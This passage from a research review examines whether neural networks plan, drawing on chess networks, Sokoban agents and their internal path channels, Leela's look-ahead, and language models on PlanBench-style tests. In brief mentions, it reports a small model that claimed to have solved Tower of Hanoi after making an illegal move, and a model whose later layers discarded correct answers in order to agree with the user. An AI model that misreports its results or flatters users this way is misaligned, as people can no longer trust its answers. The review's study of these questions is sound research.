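The network thus does worse on long mates partly because it has more chances to go wrong, but mainly because the first move is harder to find. This would happen if a fixed number of layers limited how far ahead the network could calculate. Ruoss and colleagues found some support for such a limit when they varied the number of layers in a small network but kept the number of parameters the same. Networks with two layers solved 55% of the puzzles, those with four solved 41%, and those with eight or sixteen solved about 80%. Networks with 32 layers did no better. But long mates may also be rarer in the training data, which could also explain why the network does worse on them.

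Puzzle scores are also a poor guide to playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone. The copy solved 96.8% of the random sample, but its rating fell by 258 points and it scored 22% in games against the original. Recognising a winning combination when one exists is apparently only a small part of playing a whole game well.

### Unfamiliar positions and a new goal

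Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a stricter test on unseen configurations. They removed from the training data all positions that can arise only after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as those with three white queens, and trained a transformer of the same size to copy Stockfish's preferred move. They then tested it on such positions and on chess variants.

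The network had learned how the pieces move. It chose legal moves at least 96% of the time in most of the unfamiliar sets, and 90% of the time on boards with up to 15 white knights. But on those boards, it chose Stockfish's best move only 2% of the time.

Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. It won 31 of 250 Horde games as White and 76 of 250 as Black.

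The tournament supports the expectation that a searching program copes better with unfamiliar positions, though the network was a weak player to begin with, rated only 1550 on Lichess. Its Lichess rating against people and programs was about the same in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, and so play worse when the pieces start elsewhere.

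Changing the goal also caused difficulties for search. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, because its search is designed to find checkmate and White has no king. Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version that programmers had adapted to the variant's rules, but that version needed no new training games to play for the new goal. The network could not be given a new goal, and could only reuse what it had learned from ordinary chess that happened to help, such as capturing pieces.

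### Search stored in a policy

These networks play without search, but they all learned from programs that search. Ruoss and colleagues trained their transformer on the results of 24 years of Stockfish's computation. In Leela's case, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that training pushes the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits that the search gave to each move. In the example from Go, the network learned to prefer B because a search had found the reply that refutes A. The network can then prefer B without repeating that search.

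A strong player that doesn't search shows that a policy can store much of what a search finds and apply it to positions the search never examined. It therefore isn't evidence that search was never needed. Schoppers's planner also searched in advance, but it reasoned explicitly about whole classes of situations, while the networks generalise from examples.

Monroe and colleagues trained their network on games in which Leela examined 600 positions per move. In early experiments, the type of network that guided the search in the training games made practically no difference to the strength of the networks trained on them. Monroe and colleagues concluded that the strength of the searching player matters far more than the type of network it uses.

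Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the Chessformer network further without search. The network played against itself, choosing each move in a single pass, and learned from whether its winning chances rose or fell. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of about 8. They warn that even this gain is probably an overestimate, because they picked the best of many versions.

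Most of the puzzles the network newly solved after training without search were ones it had nearly solved before. In 71% of the original network's failures, the correct move had been its second choice, and training often made it the first. But training recovered no solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. The training thus mainly reordered moves that the earlier search had already identified as promising. A longer run might have recovered more solutions.

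*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick and colleagues, 2021) examines at which stage search helps most in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own world model instead of receiving the rules. MuZero can use search to choose moves in its training games, to calculate what the network should learn from those games, and to choose moves after training. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses in tasks that included Atari games, simulated robot control and Go on a small board.

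Hamrick and colleagues found that search contributed most during learning, by giving the network better targets and leading it to more useful experience. Shallow searches worked as well as more elaborate ones except in the tasks that required the most reasoning. MuZero passes the comparison test by design, since it has an explicit search. But planning alone wasn't enough for strong generalisation to new situations in their experiments, so having a search doesn't guarantee success on the test of unseen configurations, where the world model it relies on may be wrong.

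AlphaGo Zero shows that search can still greatly improve play after training. On many easier tasks, a policy may learn nearly everything it can from search during training, so searching again during play adds little.

### Learning Sokoban without search

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network can acquire foresight without search during training or play. They trained networks on Sokoban purely by trial and error, with rewards but no world model and no examples from a planner. Most of the experiments used ten-by-ten levels with four boxes, where a wrong push is often irreversible.

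Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a definition based on internal mechanisms would have trouble with a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. In their view, a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

Their network is called a DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a network component with a memory that it can keep or overwrite at each step. In the convolutional version, the memory is a grid laid out like the board. Each cell updates its contents using its own memory, the input and the cells nearby, and all cells follow the same rule. This resembles the clerks who read each other's boards, except that the network learned its rule in training instead of being given it by a person.

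A DRC(D,N) stacks D such grids, each with its own instruction, and updates the whole stack N times before choosing an action. DRC(3,3) therefore performs nine grid updates per action, using three learned instructions. Its memory carries over to the next action, so the network can continue a calculation while it moves. Each grid also receives a summary of its whole contents, which lets information cross the board faster than it would by passing from neighbour to neighbour.

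Guez and colleagues compared this design with several others, including three built to imitate planning methods. I2A uses a learned model to simulate futures, ATreeC arranges its computation as a search tree, and VIN repeatedly passes values between neighbouring places, much as the clerks do. The table shows how many new levels each network solved.

| Network | Structure imitates planning | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
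|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | no | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (layers, no memory) | no | 14% | 96% |
| CNN (layers, no memory) | no | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | yes | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | no | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | yes | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | yes | 12% | 56% |

The designs that imitate planning did worse than the general ones with enough capacity. Their low scores may partly reflect a poor fit with this experiment. I2A, for example, had reached 90% in its original publication under somewhat different training conditions. VIN solved 97% of problems that involved finding routes through a grid with obstacles, the task it was designed for, while the DRC solved 99%.

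The ResNet's 96% is also a reason to be cautious about the DRC's 99%. The ResNet has no memory and chooses each action in one pass, so most of these levels don't require a calculation that continues from one action to the next.

### Few levels, more boxes and extra time

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on sets of 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 different levels. After training on 10,000 levels, the larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. If the larger network had used its capacity to memorise solutions, its gap should have been wider than the smaller network's.

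When trained on only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues think this is because a large collection includes many easy levels, which a network can solve by chance early in training and learn something useful for harder ones. A network that never solves a level gets no reward from which to learn how to solve it.

When tested with seven boxes, more than in training, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. An earlier study reported that I2A lost 34% in the same situation.

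In the thinking-time test, the networks had to wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level while their memory continued to update. With this extra time, the DRC networks solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, while an LSTM without a grid didn't improve. The DRC had never needed to wait during training, so the gain suggests that it had learned a calculation that stays useful when repeated.

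Having several different instructions apparently mattered more to the DRC's success than repeating one many times. DRC(9,1), which stacks nine grids and updates each once, learned more slowly at first than DRC(3,3) but ended up about as good, and it did better on the medium levels, with 94% against 91.5%. DRC(1,9), which updates a single grid nine times, was less effective than either.

DRC(9,1) solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, but took ten hours, more than twelve times as long.

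The DRC passes the test on unseen configurations and, by a modest margin, the one on thinking time. Guez and colleagues didn't look inside the network for candidate plans, and Taufeeque and colleagues later found very limited evidence that it compares them. The result on the growth of the rule set is mixed. The same parameters handle seven boxes as well as four, but all the boards were the same size, and the last part of the network accepts only that size. This fits with the prediction of Mao and colleagues that no network of fixed size can solve Sokoban in general.

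In *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025), Sergey Pastukhov describes an agent with six levels of policies. Each policy sets a subgoal for the one below it, and the lowest one moves the player, so a single decision at the top can lead to a long sequence of actions. The agent learns all the subgoals itself, whereas the designers of sketches write or derive them.

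This is mainly relevant to the growth test, because a hierarchy can describe longer plans by adding levels instead of a rule for every step. If each subgoal split into three, five rounds of splitting would turn one subgoal into 243. Whether that works on larger boards depends on finding subgoals that don't interfere with each other. The hierarchy alone doesn't pass the comparison test, because the agent could produce a chain of subgoals without weighing any alternatives.

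### OpenAI Five

Sokoban levels are short compared with the games in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Berner, Brockman and colleagues at OpenAI. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, acts about seven and a half times per second. It therefore makes roughly 20,000 decisions per match, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game and 150 in Go.

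OpenAI Five has an LSTM memory but no explicit search in training or in play. It learned over ten months by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

So a policy can act well over a very long horizon without having learned from a searching teacher. But the program didn't have to look as far ahead as the length of a match suggests. Most of its decisions concerned immediate actions such as moving and attacking, and a team can often recover from a small mistake. The designers also rewarded intermediate successes such as collecting resources, so the program didn't have to learn only from the final result. And they scripted some longer-term choices, including the order in which characters buy items.

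The program also relied on trying out strategies in an enormous number of practice matches and keeping what worked, which a robot or a person facing an irreversible decision can't do.

OpenAI Five passes the test on unseen configurations within the conditions it trained for, which included only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Its results against people can't be used to judge it on the other three tests. Each match required quick decisions from a network of fixed size, so the results don't show whether the program would have made use of more time per decision, whether it compared plans internally, or how much larger it would have to be for the full game.

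## What is found inside networks that seem to plan

To find out whether a network compares plans before it acts, researchers have to examine the numbers it computes between input and action. They have done this most thoroughly for two networks: the DRC, which learned Sokoban by trial and error, and the Leela network, which chooses a chess move in a single pass.

### Reading a plan and altering it

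Suppose a box stands in the middle of a Sokoban level, and the DRC will push it right several moves from now. To test whether the network's memory already contains this push, an investigator can train a probe. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the network's three layers together store 192 numbers for every square. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get one score for each of the four directions and one for "no box will leave this square". The highest score is the prediction. The investigators found the weights by letting the network play many levels and comparing its stored numbers with what it later did.

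A correct prediction doesn't prove that the network uses this information, so the next step is to alter it. The calculation is easy to follow with two stored numbers instead of 192. Say the square holds (2, 1) and the probe's weights for "up" are (1, 2), so the score for "up" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. To raise the score to 14 with the smallest possible change, the investigator adds a multiple of the weights. Adding (2, 4) gives (4, 5), and the new score is 4 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 14. For stored numbers *h*, weights *p* and a target score α, the general formula is

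*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, α − *h*·*p*) / ‖*p*‖²

where *h*·*p* is the current score and ‖*p*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The investigator also sets the scores for the other answers to zero and lets the network carry on. If the box now goes up instead of right, the altered numbers helped to determine the push.

On difficult levels, the box probe reached an F1 score of 86%, which requires finding most of the actual pushes with few false alarms. The probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Altering the direction at a box's square changed the push as intended in 49% of attempts. Changes that would obviously have trapped the box tended to have no effect. The success rate rose to 82.5% when researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

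Other probes show why the second step matters. One predicted which box the network would move next with an F1 score of 74%, but altering the activity it read changed the network's choice in only 5.5% of attempts. The network's activity contained this information, but its moves hardly depended on it in the form the probe read.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a separately trained DRC with smaller probes, which read only 32 numbers per square. Because a probe might compute the answer from the board even if the network had not, they also trained probes on the bare board, and these did much worse. Letting the network's probes also read the neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

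They then designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. To redirect the network, they added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with patterns from untrained probes.

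| Route altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

In the 2024 study, by contrast, altering the player's direction succeeded in only 7% of attempts. The experiments differ in difficulty, as Bush and colleagues changed several squares in simple levels where both routes led to a solution, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed single steps at random points in hard levels. The player's direction also matters only when the player isn't pushing a box, because during a push the box's route determines where the player goes.

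### How the plan forms

The DRC's plan isn't complete when a level begins. Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra updates of its memory. During those updates, the plan that the probes read predicted the network's later behavior more and more accurately. In versions of the network saved during training, extra time began to help reliably only once the network's activity contained a readable plan.

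The 2024 study shows how extra time prevents mistakes. The network solves some levels with six thinking steps but not without them. Without those steps, it puts the first box on a target about four steps too early, which can block the remaining boxes. With more time, the readable plan grows longer before the network acts.

The network also gains time without an experimenter's help. It sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it was without touching a box, even though every step costs it some reward. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 of these cycles and found several signs that they give the network time to compute:

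- Most cycles begin within the first five steps, when a wrong push could still ruin the whole level.
- The readable plan is unusually poor when a cycle starts, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. It then improves faster than usual.
- Six thinking steps at the start remove about three quarters of the early cycles.
- When the investigators retrained the network with an option to wait that cost less than walking, it often waited instead.

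Some cycles are probably accidental. But the pattern shows that the benefit of thinking time isn't just a product of the experiment, because training had already led the network to delay its moves when its plan was poor.

These results don't show whether the network uses the time to extend one plan or to compare several. Bush and colleagues published pictures in which several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some, the network drops a direct route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. The pictures are selected examples, so the evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence from the interventions that it has them.

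### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the trained network from the 2024 study and worked out much of its mechanism from the weights. Each of the network's three layers produces 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square. After inspecting all 96 channels, the researchers concluded that 59 hold parts of the route ahead, and named these path channels. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the network will push a box right from that square. Researchers can therefore read the plan directly from single channels, without a probe.

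The other 37 channels mostly mark objects such as targets, pick out the next action, or have no meaning the investigators could identify. To test this division, the investigators erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the success rate by 58%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 11%. There are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the success rate by 41%.

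Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover the steps after that. This lets the network plan two pushes on the same square. If one box must move right through a square and another must later move down through it, a long-term channel stores the downward push until the first box has gone. The stored value then moves to a short-term channel.

### Plan extension kernels

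A kernel, or filter, is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square to update its value from the values nearby. Plan extension kernels are filters that lengthen a path. Imagine a corridor of six squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. To solve it, the player has to push the box right from each of the squares 1 to 5. Filters that respond to boxes and targets first switch on the "box right" channel at both ends of the route. One extension kernel then copies the activity a square to the right, and another copies it a square to the left:

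| Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | on | off | off | off | on |
| First | on | on | off | on | on |
| Second | on | on | on | on | on |

In this idealised case, the halves meet after two updates and the plan is complete. The real network uses many overlapping channels, and on a large board its paths can grow by seven to ten squares within the first four steps.

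Other filters pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so that a path can turn a corner. These filters are weaker than the straight ones, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Targets and walls produce negative values that stop the path from growing past them. The extension kernels also encode what a push does, since a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. They therefore form part of a world model, although nobody gave the network one or trained it to predict the next position.

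The same filters remove dead ends. In one level, a path growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it can continue up or turn. The straight filter is stronger, so the path continues up, turns at a wall and runs into a second wall. The negative value at that second wall spreads back along the path and weakens it as far as the junction. The other branch can then grow until it meets the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

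They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a path was about to fade next to a negative value. The intervention prevented the fading in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

If a box can reach its target by going down then right or right then down, both routes appear at first. But at each square, the short-term channel for one direction lowers the values in the channels for the others, so a route that starts slightly stronger suppresses the other within a step or two. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

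The researchers found path channels, extension kernels and this kind of competition in four more networks they trained separately. The competition appeared after 19 million of the two billion training steps.

### Whether the Sokoban network searches

When choosing a route for a single box, the DRC comes very close to search as the 2024 study defines it. It generates partial routes, its filters predict where each push would take the box, obstacles lower the value of a blocked route, and the network chooses the route with the highest value. Intervening on these values changes which route it chooses, as the test based on comparing candidate plans requires.

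The 2024 study looked for a number that gave the value of each plan but did not find one. The later work suggests that no such number exists in one place, because each plan's value is the strength of its path, which is spread over many squares.

The DRC's path values are also unusual because they don't record length, even though every extra step reduces the reward. In the cycling example, the clerks wrote down riding times, so anyone could compare the total length of two routes. The DRC usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path connects first. Researchers tested this by starting the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each lacked two squares, the network chose the long route. It chose the short route when the long one lacked three squares and the short one still lacked two.

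Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and that the values it learned differ from the reward in harmless ways. However, it isn't a general optimiser, because its filters encode pushes, walls and targets in Sokoban. Nobody can expect the same process to work for a different goal.

Sokoban is hard because one box can block another, which is also what the account covers least. The investigators can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. They also report that a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the network searches for routes, but it doesn't show whether the network also compares different orders for moving the boxes.

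The same small set of filters can work on larger boards. In the 2024 study, researchers replaced the network's final stage, which accepts only one board size, with one that accepts any. The network then solved some levels three to four times as large as those in training, but only 64 of the 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It solved zig-zag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15 but none beyond that, no matter how long it computed before moving. The 2025 study found that activity fades along very long paths. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 raised the limit for zig-zags to 25 by 25. The rules were thus general enough for longer plans, but training had made the signals only as strong as small boards required.

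### Looking ahead in Leela

The DRC's board-shaped memory and repeated filters favour this kind of path-finding. Leela's policy network instead passes each chess position once through 15 different layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether it still represents future moves. The network has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for a move at the square where the piece would land.

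Jenner and colleagues needed positions that simple rules were unlikely to solve. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela failed to solve. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third.

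To see which squares mattered, they made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both positions, then ran it again on the original with the activity at a single square in one layer replaced by the activity from the changed position. If Leela had given the correct first move a probability of 50%, replacing the activity at the third move's square in layer 10 would reduce that probability to about 13% on average. Replacing it at the most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the change to the position would reduce the probability only to about 37%.

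The activity at h4 has to affect the decision about g6 somehow. A transformer's attention heads carry information between positions in its input, which here are the chess squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. It has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares (including each square paired with itself). In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting only the connection between those two moves' squares would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Cutting the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

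Jenner and colleagues also found heads that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information away from its destination square. This had a similarly large effect in 60% of cases, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what the piece could do from its future square. A probe also identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

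These results show that Leela uses information about the move it would make after its next one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares lines of play. The results also come from an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

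### Further moves and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for the player's moves further ahead. Probes could still detect the seventh move (the player's fourth), but with low accuracy. Changing the activity at the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied widely.

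The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, whether this happens at the start of the line or a few moves later. This is evidence against a separate rule for each distance, since the same mechanism works at several points in a line. But the mechanism depends on a particular pattern of captures. In puzzles where the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head mattered much.

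Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gives a probability of about one half. Disturbing the network's activity at the square of one line's third move often made it more likely to choose the other line's first move. This comes close to meeting the comparison test, because the prospects of one line affect the choice between them, but the experiment didn't find an estimate of each line's worth.

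According to Cruz, it's impossible to tell from the evidence whether the network plans or only matches sophisticated patterns, partly because both descriptions may fit the same mechanism. A head that reacts to captures follows a simple rule, but a few layers of such heads might trace the consequences of a sacrifice.

### Solutions that later layers discard

Look-ahead and habits can also conflict inside the same network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies Leela's final stage to the activity of earlier layers, which shows the move the network would output if it stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong.

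The look-ahead mechanism also worked in the puzzles that Leela failed. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles that Leela solved. Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move. Its last layers generally favour moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers weakened the preference for reducing threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

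With this intervention, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. A preference for safety presumably helps in most games but hurts in puzzles selected for their surprising solutions. To check whether training had taught Leela the wrong thing, the researchers ran the search that produces its training data on the same puzzles. The search devoted 93% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution.

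A wrong move doesn't prove that a network failed to look ahead. Even when researchers find a look-ahead mechanism inside a network, that mechanism may not decide the move.

### Networks that seem to use only a collection of rules

Arithmetic is the best-known case of a network solving a task without the textbook procedure. A child adds long numbers digit by digit and carries the ones. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) reports that language models instead use a "bag of heuristics", in which many individual neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely.

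In a made-up example, a network has to add 43 and 25. One neuron might favour answers between 60 and 75, based on the rough size of the two numbers. Another might favour answers ending in 8, because the last digits are 3 and 5. Only 68 satisfies both. Neither neuron adds the numbers, but with enough such neurons the correct answer usually gets the most support.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises later work on these neurons. They form a small part of the network, mostly in its middle and later layers, and a single neuron can take part in several heuristics. Removing them severely damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact. The heuristics therefore help produce the answers and don't just correlate with them.

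The board game Othello provides a similar case. Jenner and colleagues mention networks that learn only from lists of moves but still keep track of which discs are where. In a 2024 post on LessWrong, researchers reported evidence that one of these networks, Othello-GPT, reconstructs the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. For example, if a player has just placed a disc on one square and the next two squares in a row are occupied in a certain way, a rule might change the colour of the disc in between. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contained a more compact procedure.

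Neither case is an example of planning. A short sum has no later steps that depend on a decision, and Othello-GPT predicts legal moves, not good ones. Both cases show that the existence of a neat algorithm for a task is no evidence that a network trained on the task uses it. They also show that a collection of rules can do some parts of a planner's work. A searching program also has to work out the current state of the board, and its search could use the result whether it came from one procedure or from hundreds of rules.

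The arithmetic neurons differ from the Sokoban network's rules more in how they combine than in size. An extension kernel is as simple as a neuron that favours answers ending in 8, but the kernels apply repeatedly to one another's results, so a few of them can produce paths of many lengths. The arithmetic neurons, as described, mostly work in parallel, each adding support to an answer. Handling much longer numbers this way would probably take many more neurons, unless the model wrote out intermediate steps.

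### Words that a language model prepares in advance

A language model may represent tokens before it writes them. Jenner and colleagues cite work from 2023 showing that probes can recover future tokens to some extent from a model's activity at earlier positions. That work didn't focus on whether this information influences what the model writes next.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", they found activity for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. The rhyming word was therefore part of a plan in the causal sense, since the researchers could detect it in advance and changing it changed the words leading up to it.

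The horizon here is a single line of verse. The model can also settle on the last word and choose the others as it goes, just as the robot with the package can keep to one target and decide each step on the way. Several rhymes being active at once suggests that the model has alternatives available, but doesn't alone show that it predicts how each line would turn out and picks the best one.

Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompt the researchers examined. Their own account of the Sokoban network relies on its weights, which are the same for every level. They also observe that language models are far more complex than the Sokoban network, but the mechanisms researchers have explained in them are mostly simpler than the network's own. Researchers who find a short mechanism in a large model may learn little from it about how the model handles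 a long task.

Language models, like chess networks, can discard a correct result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* mentions studies in which the right answer could be read from a model's middle layers, but later layers replaced it. This happened after the prompt had given false examples or, in a 2026 study, because the model tended to agree with the user.

### Why simple rules are easier to find

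The Sokoban network is an example of the bias towards simple rules that the LessWrong post warned about. In 2024 the investigators found no comparison between plans. A year later, some of the same people examined the same network and found rival paths that suppress each other. To see this competition, they had to label nearly a hundred channels and trace the weights between them.

One reason for the difference is that a simple rule can be visible in one place, such as a neuron that responds to sums between 60 and 75, which an investigator can check on its own. A search may consist of many small interactions that each look unremarkable. Cruz found, for example, that probes could read the opponent's replies in Leela, but interventions on single squares showed no clear effect when those replies landed on squares of their own. The network might not use the replies, or it might use them in a form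 too spread out for such an intervention to detect.

Complex procedures are also harder to look for without knowing the answer in advance. Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles that Leela got wrong because they wouldn't have known which line of play to look for. If the network follows a mistaken line in those positions, their method can't detect it.

Every such study also leaves something unexplained. The investigators couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels in the Sokoban network. Nikankin and colleagues list neurons that clearly affect arithmetic but fit none of their heuristics, and suggest that these may also be heuristics, ones whose triggers no one has yet identified. The neurons could equally be parts of a more general procedure, and counting them as evidence for either view before someone explains them assumes what the study is meant to show.

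Researchers can also be biased toward finding planning. Those who expect it choose tasks that call for it, train probes to read plans, and publish pictures in which routes appear to grow. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions where look-ahead was likely, so their results can't show how often Leela relies on it in ordinary games. Comparisons with random networks and untrained probes guard against finding plans that aren't there, but they can't correct for the choice of positions.

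Of the two errors, wrongly claiming that a network contains a certain mechanism is easier to correct, because interventions can test the claim's predictions. For example, one such prediction is that cutting the links between rival paths should leave both of them active. A claim that a network contains only simple rules is harder to test because it covers every part of the network, including the parts that nobody has explained. The positive findings in Sokoban and chess are therefore better supported than any general conclusion that networks don't search.

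## Language models on planning tasks

Researchers can't yet trace a long plan inside a large language model the way Taufeeque and colleagues did in the Sokoban network, so they mostly study these models' behavior. They give a model planning problems, then change the problems in ways that should cause errors if the model reproduces familiar patterns but not if it works from the rules.

### How the tests work

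Many of the problems come from classical planning and use a formal language called PDDL. A domain file lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and a task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planning program reads these files directly, while a language model receives them as text, or receives a description in ordinary English, and has to write a sequence of actions.

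Researchers check a model's plan with a validator, a program that carries out the plan one action at a time and rejects it if an action's conditions don't hold or the final state doesn't meet the goal. Reading only the end of an answer can be misleading. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model called Qwen3-4B had to list the 127 moves that solve the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi. Its answer put a larger disc on a smaller one at move 23, continued for 40 more moves, and ended with a statement that all the discs had reached the target peg.

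The web contains many descriptions of stacking blocks, so a model might also answer from memory. To test for this, researchers keep a problem's structure and change its names. The action "pick up" might become "zorf" and block A might become "q7", while the action's conditions and effects stay the same. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name. If a language model does much worse after the change, it was relying on the original words. PlanBench, a collection of tests that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, includes a renamed Blocks World called Mystery Blocksworld.

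Finally, researchers can make the problems larger. A model might solve most problems with four or five blocks using stored patterns, but with hundreds of blocks it needs a method that works at any size.

### From PlanBench to competition problems

In 2024, the best ordinary language model on PlanBench, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.5% of the Blocks World problems. Such models did very badly on a renamed version of the problems, so *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) attributed their success on the original version to approximate retrieval from memory.

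OpenAI's o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Earlier models had solved only a few per cent of the renamed problems. In Logistics, renaming lowered its score from 94% to 52%. The model still depended heavily on the names, but familiar wording can't explain its success on the renamed problems. Its gains didn't carry over reliably to longer problems or to problems without a solution.

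In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test than PlanBench and later extended it to models from 2026. PlanBench's Blocks World problems have at most five blocks, and their shortest plans take at most 16 steps. The new test has problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. It covers eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 newly generated tasks in each. Any valid plan counted, however long. The language models had one attempt per task and no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes.

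| System | Solved with original names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

These results contradict the earlier conclusion that language models can't plan, at least if planning means producing valid plans for new problems. Renaming the domains reduced the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by only 14. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the renamed domains, including Sokoban, from their structure. But this doesn't explain the small drop, because its score fell by seven both in those four domains (from 104 to 97) and in the others (from 141 to 134).

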